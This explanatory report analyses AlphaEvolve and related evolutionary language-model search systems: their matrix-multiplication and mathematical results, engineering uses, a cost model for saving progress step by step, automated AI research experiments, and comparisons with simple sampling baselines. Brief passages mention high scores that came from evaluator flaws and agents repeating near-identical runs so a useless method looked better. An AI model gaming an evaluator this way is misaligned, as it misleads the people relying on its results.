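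The evolved program added random noise at several points and sometimes replaced values, which helped it escape local optima. It also penalised very large values and values far from whole or half numbers. Using complex numbers, it found a decomposition with 48 terms. The resulting algorithm also multiplies real matrices exactly. The starting program in the published code already used complex numbers, so the researchers had included them in the search space before the first model call.

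According to Novikov and colleagues, these changes to the program took 15 mutations. This number is the *lineage depth*, the number of successive modifications between the starting program and a given candidate. A search may score thousands of candidates, but most are not ancestors of the winner. The code grew by 150 lines, or about ten per mutation.

Fifteen dependent steps make a short chain. Even with no checking, an agent that succeeded at 99% of its steps would complete all 15 of them 86% of the time. AlphaEvolve also scored each program before building on it. Finding the next improvement was much harder than staying on course from one improvement to the next, and the system could try many proposals for each one. One lineage of 15 is little evidence of how the same loop would do on a problem that needed hundreds of dependent steps.

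The evolved programs reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. Multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, for example, took 63 multiplications instead of 66. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records. Most results came from the simple starting program, but for some sizes the researchers did better by adding their own ideas to it.

#### An earlier algorithm and later improvements

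AlphaEvolve was probably not the first method to find an algorithm of this kind with 48 multiplications, although Novikov and colleagues describe it that way. Kaporin had already reported one, found with a conventional numerical method, in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024). That paper's reference list cites a check of the algorithm up to rounding error, which is weaker than AlphaEvolve's exact decomposition.

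The two algorithms also differ. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's into one that uses only real numbers. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) later proved, in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, that no such change exists for Kaporin's. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is therefore new and more useful, but Kaporin's result suggests that 48 multiplications could be reached without a language model.

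Dumas and colleagues found their conversion by studying the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's decomposition. The converted algorithm uses only fractions, so it works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran and colleagues later showed that no equivalent version uses only whole numbers.

Later work has mostly reduced the cost of the additions. If an algorithm with 48 multiplications needs *s* other operations, multiplying large *n*×*n* matrices takes roughly *c* × *n*^2.7925 operations, where

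*c* = 1 + *s*/(48 − 16)

The 2025 version needed 315 other operations, so *c* was about 10.84. In October, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced *s* to 204 and *c* to 7.375. Converting the matrices to other coordinates first lowered *c* to about 5.67. The paper gives 5 as the corresponding figure for Strassen's method. Ignoring smaller terms, the new algorithm therefore needs fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 4,500 rows. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) presents a separate variant that reduces rounding errors.

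The number of multiplications has not fallen further. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still lists 48 as the best known. An algorithm with 47 multiplications has existed since 2022, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

### More than 50 other problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal.

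Most of the published improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. In the circle-packing problem, it raised the sum of the radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358. It lowered a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. A few gains were larger. For example, when packing hexagons into a bigger hexagon, it reduced the bigger hexagon's side from 4.000 to 3.942.

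The percentages describe a carefully chosen set of problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested many of them and advised on how to formulate them. Solving each one means finding an object that a program can check and score, so a 20% success rate on them is weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would do on open problems in general.

### Removing parts of the system

To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues ran it on matrix multiplication with one part missing at a time. They tested five reduced versions:

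- Every call started from the original program, so no candidate built on another.
- The prompt contained no added background.
- The system did not evolve its own instructions.
- The model could change only the measure of error, not the whole file.
- A single small model made all the proposals.

The researchers repeated the first two tests on the problem of spheres touching a central sphere. Every reduced version did worse than the full system, and they concluded that each component made a significant difference. They averaged each result over three runs, which is enough to show large effects but not to rank the components reliably.

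In the version without evolution, every new program is a direct modification of the deliberately simple starting program, so the model has to make all the useful changes in a single reply. The poor results show that accumulating changes helped under those conditions, but not how much it would still help if the model started from a better program.

### Engineering gains at Google

Google's engineering problems suited AlphaEvolve because the company already measured the quantities it wanted to improve. One of them was assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors cannot take more work, so those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines for each job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the final rule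 gives the machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, and the last two favour machines where the job would use similar shares of processing power and memory, so that neither runs out long before the other.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the researchers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then introduced the rule across all its data centres, where measurements confirmed the gain found in simulation. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred it to one from deep reinforcement learning partly because it was a few lines of code that engineers could read and debug.

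In a second project, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing matrices into tiles in the code that multiplies them during Gemini's training. The code ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The work took days, where engineers would have needed months. For another model, AlphaEvolve made the central attention computation 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster.

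AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, although other design software independently found the same simplification later in the process. In all these projects, Google limited the damage a bad candidate could do. The scheduling rule ranked only machines that could run the job, the tiling rule could not change the result of a multiplication, and people checked the final attention code and the circuit.

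### Testing 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* shows AlphaEvolve's strengths in mathematics more fully because it also reports failures. Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano wrote it with Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner. They ran the system on 67 problems, some already solved, and documented every problem they tried, however briefly. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours.

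AlphaEvolve ran in two modes. In *search mode*, it evolved programs that searched for solutions to a problem of fixed size. In *generalizer mode*, it had to write a program that worked for every size, and the evaluator averaged the program's scores over many sizes. Generalizer mode was harder, but it could produce patterns that mathematicians could understand and prove. It worked better when the researchers showed the model good solutions only for small sizes.

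AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction in most cases and improved on it in several. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) also credits it with finding an optimal tile arrangement for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem.

Progress on one problem, about *convolution*, a standard way of combining a function with itself, depended on both competition and extra computing. The best lower bound had been 0.8892. AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues ran their search for longer, and after a few hours it also began to use gradients. It eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

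#### Recall and search

Some successes came from the model's knowledge of mathematics. For several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve wrote down the optimal function within one or two rounds, apparently because the model recognised the problem. On the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the model did not seem to connect the score with the published results. The true constant is about 1.5675, but search mode stopped at 1.508 and generalizer mode at 1.5. Hints from an earlier paper raised the generalizer result to about 1.533. Although this problem is also harder, because the most natural functions are not optimal, the contrast suggests that matching a known record is weaker evidence of successful search than setting a new one.

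#### The effect of expert hints

The clearest test of giving AlphaEvolve a hint involved Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite geometry such that every point, whether or not it is in the set, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. In a plane with *q*² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only a multiple of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, far more when *q* is large, but didn't tell it how to build one. It immediately found sets close to this and later reached the stated size.

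Other problems needed more help. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) by itself. It reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. They report that users who were experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

The few hours of set-up therefore don't include the years these experts spent learning what to suggest. Formulating the problem can also take much longer in other fields. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. Much of the sustained reasoning in these projects went into deciding what the loop should search for.

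#### Costs and choice of model

On one of the convolution problems, the researchers compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still much better value, and it could beat the published record for a few dollars. But on Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only the best model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

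Running more searches in parallel produced results sooner but used more calls in total. Although the searches shared their best constructions, they still did work that a slower sequence of calls would have avoided.

#### From a construction to a proof

For one family of problems, the researchers passed AlphaEvolve's results to other AI systems. A *Kakeya set* in a finite geometry contains a line in every direction, and again the aim is to make it small. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime number *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is at most

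*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Earlier work had established the first two terms, so the improvement was in the small remaining term.

Google's reasoning system Deep Think then derived a formula for the size and a proof of it. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

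This sequence worked only for fairly simple proofs. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was so complicated that Deep Think struggled to analyse it. The researchers simplified it themselves and obtained a better result, which Tao developed in a separate paper.

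#### Where it fell short

AlphaEvolve searches for examples, so it can usually improve only one side of a bound. A better packing, for instance, shows that a certain density is possible but doesn't rule out a higher one. AlphaEvolve worked best when the score changed smoothly. In a problem about touching cylinders, a score based on the distances between them guided the search better than a count of the touching pairs would have. Some high scores came from flaws in the evaluator.

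Even with suitable scores, some searches missed known answers. One problem has a family of curves believed to be optimal, but AlphaEvolve found only the circle. On a problem in Fourier analysis, it lowered a bound to 0.3216, but other mathematicians had already announced a bound of 0.3102.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea. The results on the 67 problems fit this conclusion, because the largest gains often followed a suggestion from someone who knew the subject.

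### Uses and commercial release in 2026

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The same progress report gives results from science, infrastructure and other companies:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning flows in electricity grids | A model found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
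| Simulating molecules on a quantum processor | Circuits with a tenth of the previous error |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less excess data written to storage |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice the speed, with better quality |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Molecular modelling at Schrödinger | About four times faster |

Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve improved bounds on Ramsey numbers in combinatorics and helped solve problems posed by Erdős. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months.

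These figures come from the company that sells the system, and they include no count of unsuccessful projects. The saving in delivery distance is close to what the customer wants. The electricity result is further from practical use, and Google's Pushmeet Kohli describes it as a demonstration in simulations. All the examples involve a quantity that a computer could measure repeatedly while the search ran.

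Google announced AlphaEvolve's release to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all of them on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Customers still have to provide a working algorithm to start from and define what counts as an improvement.

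## The argument that selection can replace sustained reasoning

AlphaEvolve reached its algorithm with 48 multiplications through 15 successive changes, and no model call had to remember the ones before it. The argument that selection can replace sustained reasoning extends this to research in general. It has four premises:

1. A path of improvements leads to the solution, and the evaluator registers each one.
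2. One short model call can find each improvement.
3. The program database keeps what the search has gained.
4. The project can afford enough evaluations.

If all four premises hold, no single reasoner has to stay coherent throughout. The argument is valid, so how often it applies depends on how often the premises are true.

### What saving each step is worth

As an illustration, suppose a solution needs 15 changes in a fixed order, and each model call independently has a 1% chance of making the next change correctly. If no progress is saved between calls, a chain of calls has to get all 15 changes right in a row. It succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁵, or once in 10³⁰ tries.

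With an evaluator and a database added, the harness saves the result when a call makes the right change, and later calls only have to find the next one. Each change takes 100 calls on average, so all 15 take about 1,500. The standard deviation is about 385 calls, so most runs would finish after between 1,100 and 1,900 calls.

A search that saves each improvement can retry one step at a time, so its total waiting time is the sum of the waits for each step. Without saving, every step must succeed in the same attempt, and the chances of success multiply. The model can be wrong 99% of the time and the search still succeeds, as long as the evaluator identifies the one good reply in a hundred. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch's evaluator this way to guard against the model's confabulations.

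### Stretches without a signal

The calculation changes if some improvements do not show up in the score. Suppose *m* changes must all be in place before the score moves. A candidate with only one of them scores the same as its parent, so the harness does not favor it. A single call then has to make all *m* changes at once. The probability of this is 0.01^*m*, so the search needs about 100^*m* calls. Three changes take about a million calls, and four take about a hundred million.

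The table shows this for the same 15-change solution. In each row, one group of changes has no effect on the score until the whole group is complete, while each of the other changes affects the score individually.

| Changes in the longest stretch without a signal | Changes with their own signal | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 13 | 11,300 |
| 3 | 12 | About 1 million |
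| 4 | 11 | About 100 million |

The solution is the same length in every row, so the coherence the task requires depends far more on the longest stretch without a signal than on the total number of steps.

If each change succeeds with probability *p*, the longest stretch that *N* calls can be expected to cover is

*m* = log *N* / log(1/*p*)

With a million calls and *p* at 1%, this gives a stretch of 3 changes. Making a hundred times as many calls adds only one more. With a million calls, raising *p* to 10% extends the stretch to 6 changes, raising it to 50% gives about 20, and raising it to 90% gives about 131. But a model that can make 131 dependent changes without feedback already has much of the coherence that the search was meant to make unnecessary.

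Real searches can do better or worse than this. A harness may keep candidates that score no better than their parents, and some will happen to contain half of a needed pair, so the search takes fewer attempts. If half of the pair makes the score worse, selection tends to remove it, and the search takes more attempts. The grid of circles described earlier is a local optimum for this reason.

People can also shorten a stretch without a signal of progress by adding one. AlphaEvolve's evaluator for matrix multiplication gave higher scores to programs that matched the current record more often, even before any program beat it. But someone first had to work out that this was a useful sign of progress.

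### How much one call can do

One reply from the model can contain several changes that depend on one another. Novikov and colleagues publish a sample AlphaEvolve prompt that instructs the model to keep its edits consistent, for example by defining any new setting that the code refers to. The evolved matrix program adds random noise in one part of the code and sets the allowed range of that noise in another, and it would normally crash if only the first edit were made.

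In the simple model above, such a pair would take 10,000 calls. But a competent programmer who writes one of these edits also writes the other, and so does a good language model. The assumption of independent steps is therefore too pessimistic for edits that are obviously connected. This may partly explain why AlphaEvolve gained from stronger models.

The assumption is more reasonable when the connection itself is the discovery. For example, researchers noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's cap set program. Their work on it raised no score until the redesigned search ran, but it led to most of the gain. A short call that could only edit the *priority* function could not have made that improvement.

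### What the database keeps

Storing programs and their scores keeps the search from losing its best candidate, but it may not preserve the reason a change worked. Each prompt also shows only a few stored programs, so a useful idea can stay in the database without affecting the search. Novikov and colleagues say the main purpose of AlphaEvolve's database is to bring back earlier ideas at the right time.

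Showing the model more history can make the search worse. *PACEvolve* (2026) describes "context pollution", in which the record of earlier experiments biases new candidates. It also finds that searches get stuck in local optima, and that rigid rules for combining candidates waste what parallel searches have found. An evolutionary search avoids the problems of a long context only if its harness leaves out the right parts of the history.

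Gains can also interfere with one another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves or other AI systems, lists interacting updates among the main constraints, along with feedback quality and independent validation. A change that helps one program may do nothing for another, so a harness cannot simply add together the best ideas from different islands.

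Finally, the database may keep a candidate that scored well only by chance. If scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of 100 equally good candidates will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and later calls will build on it. This doesn't happen in circle packing, where the same list of circles always gets the same score, but it can happen when scoring involves training a neural network, because training it twice usually gives two different results.

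### Whether the project can afford enough evaluations

The 1,500 calls in the illustration also require 1,500 evaluations. These take 25 minutes on one processor if each lasts one second, but 150,000 hours if each lasts 100 hours, which AlphaEvolve allows.

Running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait for each improvement, but improvements that depend on one another still have to come in order. If scoring a candidate takes a day, 15 successive improvements take at least 15 days, however many machines are available. Novikov and colleagues note that slow evaluations limit how many consecutive mutations a search can make, unless the work within each evaluation can run in parallel. They also exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. A laboratory that could test ten candidates a week would need almost three years to test 1,500.

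### Replacing memory, error correction and planning

A researcher who stays coherent for months remembers earlier work, notices mistakes and decides what to do next. A search system can take over each of these tasks to a different extent.

*Replacing memory* is the easiest. It works when the stored candidate contains everything the next call needs. A program comes close, because a model can read it and the harness can run it. The state of a research project is harder to write down because it includes the reasons for past decisions, doubts about certain data and unexplained results.

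Selection can replace error correction only if it rejects bad work before anything builds on it. An evaluator does this well for errors that affect the score, but it misses all other errors.

Planning is the hardest part of sustained reasoning for selection to replace. When every useful step raises the score, selection needs no plan, because each improvement provides the starting point for the next. But when several useful steps in a row don't change the score, someone has to choose each one for what it will make possible later, which the score doesn't measure.

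In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people did much of the planning before the search began. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?" In FunSearch, people also settled much of the "how" by supplying a program skeleton. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that the model therefore didn't have to recreate known parts of the program, where a mistake could ruin the whole candidate. Newer agents that plan their own search take over some of this work.

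### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how far a system can get by replacing only memory and error correction. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

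Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier moves or positions. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed on to the next call.

To catch errors, the harness asked for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single reply is right with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with one another. The vote then chooses the right move with probability

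1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If one reply in a thousand is wrong and *k* is 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion times. The chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 99.9%. With one reply per move and no voting, that chance would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

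Voting works less well if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, so the harness discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format and generated another. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

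The study also calculates the expected cost when each call has to make *m* moves instead of one, which includes the factor 1/*p*^(*m*−1). With one error per thousand moves, this factor is 2.7 for calls of 1,000 moves and about 22,000 for calls of 10,000. The cost rises exponentially with the number of moves made without a check, as it does in evolutionary search, but much more slowly because each move is so easy.

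The system had no evaluator during the run, and voting is a limited substitute for one. Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so unlike an evaluator, it cannot pick out one good proposal among a hundred bad ones. The puzzle also makes memory unusually simple, since the only information the next call needs from earlier ones is the position of the disks and the last move.

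Above all, the researchers supplied the plan by putting the strategy in every prompt. They did this to separate *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one). In this puzzle, the models often suggest the same strategy without help, and a short program can produce every move, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is strong evidence that a system of short calls can reliably execute a known plan, but it is not evidence that such a system can find an unknown one.

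Meyerson and colleagues have started working on that problem too. In their preliminary method, some agents propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The method gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but people have long known how to break multiplication into small steps. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be broken down suitably, or would take too much computing to break down.

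### Positions on automated research

Despite these limits, Meyerson and colleagues are among the most optimistic about short calls. They suggest that splitting tasks into tiny steps could solve problems on the scale of whole organisations without relying on continually better models. They think current models already have almost all the raw intelligence needed.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel bases this on how well AI solves well-scoped problems, not on any particular search method, and thinks this ability will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so settling a long list of conjectures has limited value for them, whereas AI companies need little theory and mainly want to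 know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter.

Patel expects much of this progress to come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas. One example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Many researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, before the design appeared in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. An evolutionary search might find such a combination if partial versions improved the score. If only the complete design did, the search would run for a long time without any improvement in the score to guide it.

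Patel also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. The conclusion about AI covers every way the company uses it in research, so it does not show how much search contributed.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without that ability. This is a good reply for problems that someone has already stated. But it does little to show that selection can replace sustained reasoning, because an incomplete proof has no obvious score to select on.

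Cindy Wu objected that Patel had passed over the hardest part, which is defining the measure to be improved. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague concepts into measures that are hard to game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has good measures. The main one is the loss on held-out text, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and how fast a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements in learning algorithms tend to spread to other uses, as the transformer did after researchers invented it for translation.

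Held-out loss meets Wu's objection fairly well for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because it is objective and registers small gains. The test with general relativity is objective too, but if a model never gets close, the search has nothing to build on, and each attempt to improve the training method would require training another model.

Experiments on automated AI research have produced mixed results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in another model, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and used benchmark scores to guide its next attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers,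 who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had not used. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

Eight hours is short for a research project, so the comparison does not measure what the same people could do in a month. Chen and colleagues also chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already measured progress on them. They contrast these problems with others, such as supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge, which have no comparable score.

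*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a less encouraging test by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a published technique that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let a useless method look better by chance.

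Epoch AI also tested whether models could match the published result when they already knew the technique. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training fell short, as did Fable 5 when given the full text. In the Towers of Hanoi, supplying the plan was enough because it divided the work into tiny steps of known form, but a research paper leaves much more for the agent to work out. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and executing them remain bottlenecks. Their test covers only one technique and used agents instead of an evolutionary search, so a well-designed evaluator loop might have done better with the same budget.

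Robert Lange of the company Sakana AI works on an evolutionary system called Shinka Evolve. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), he argues that systems like AlphaEvolve can optimise solutions to fixed problems, but that real scientific progress requires the problems to evolve as well. A system that chose its own problems would need a way to score them, but a problem's value may not become clear for years.

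Wen takes a middle position on systems that improve AI. Existing studies show that these systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but do not yet show that the improvement reliably accelerates.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two forecasts of the odds that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the odds at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, puts them at more than 50%. Both forecasts cover every route to that outcome, including models that can reason coherently for much longer, so neither is an estimate of what search could achieve without such models.

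## What the search procedure adds to repeated sampling

The simplest way to use a thousand model calls on a problem is to ask the same question a thousand times and keep the best answer, which is called *repeated sampling* or *best-of-N*. It can use the same model, evaluator and problem formulation as an evolutionary search, but no answer builds on an earlier one. If it finds equally good solutions, the evolutionary procedure is not the reason the search succeeded.

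AlphaEvolve's developers found that their system did worse without evolution, but they tested this on only two problems. In 2026 several groups ran broader comparisons. Some also tested *hill climbing*, in which every call modifies the best program found so far. It accumulates improvements but has no islands, archive of varied programs or special rules for choosing parents.

### ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve

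AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most of these comparisons use two open systems. OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with islands and a MAP-Elites archive. Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to reach good results with fewer programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes three main additions to the basic loop.

The first is a rule for choosing the parent program. Each program's chance of selection is proportional to

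*w* = σ(λ(*F* − *F*₀)) / (1 + *n*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *F* is the program's score, *F*₀ is the median score, λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores, and *n* is the number of programs already made from it. A program with no offspring is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one with the same score and nine offspring.

The second addition is a novelty filter, which compares each new program with those on its island and rejects near-copies before the evaluator runs them. The third is a method for choosing among several language models, which favours those whose edits have produced programs better than the parent programs.

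ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles after only 150 programs. In its developers' own tests, the weighted rule for choosing parent programs did better than hill climbing, which improved quickly and then levelled off, and best-of-N did worst. The novelty filter also helped considerably.

### Two simple baselines on nine problems

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. *Independent sampling* is repeated sampling as described above. *Sequential sampling* works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, the prompt also shows three programs from the previous generation with their scores, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten generations, the search starts again from nothing.

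Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a budget of $20 per problem, and the same prompts, which contained as little expert knowledge as possible. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
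| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
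| Spheres touching a central sphere | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

In two of the ties, every method reached the same value, which suggests that those problems are too easy to distinguish the methods. Some of the other differences are tiny. But on the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, none of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison doesn't show whether its search procedure mattered.

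Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed several results. But they tuned some of its settings in its favour, and Robert Lange, who leads the ShinkaEvolve project, helped with the runs. OpenEvolve, which they ran with OpenAI models, crashed on three problems and scored 2.541 on circle packing, the same as the simple grid with one extra circle in a gap.

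The baselines also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In six of ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such contests, but independent sampling did so in only two. Programs written in one attempt almost never ran on the competition data, so the researchers had to add an error-repair step to both baselines. Feedback from earlier attempts clearly helped in these competitions, but selection by score was not essential.

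### How much people contribute through formulation and prompts

In the same study, changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search method. The *uncertainty inequality* concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each is never negative beyond some distance from zero. The problem is to find how small the product of these two distances can be, and any suitable function gives an upper bound.

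Earlier mathematicians had built such a function from four Hermite polynomials and obtained a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison adjusted the same four terms and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The change in formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the earlier searches had.

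The researchers also made the search space smaller by limiting the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, and all three methods then stopped at 2.514. On these problems, the formulation people had chosen set an upper limit that every method could reach.

Prompts also contain human knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests using circles of different sizes, placing some carefully at the corners and edges, and applying particular optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this expert prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt containing little expert knowledge. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the four successes had been distributed at random among them, all three expert-prompt runs would still have succeeded one time in five.

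The same prompt made both baselines slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that its writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. But once the prompt included a function that calculates the best radii for any given set of centres, 1,000 independent samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing.

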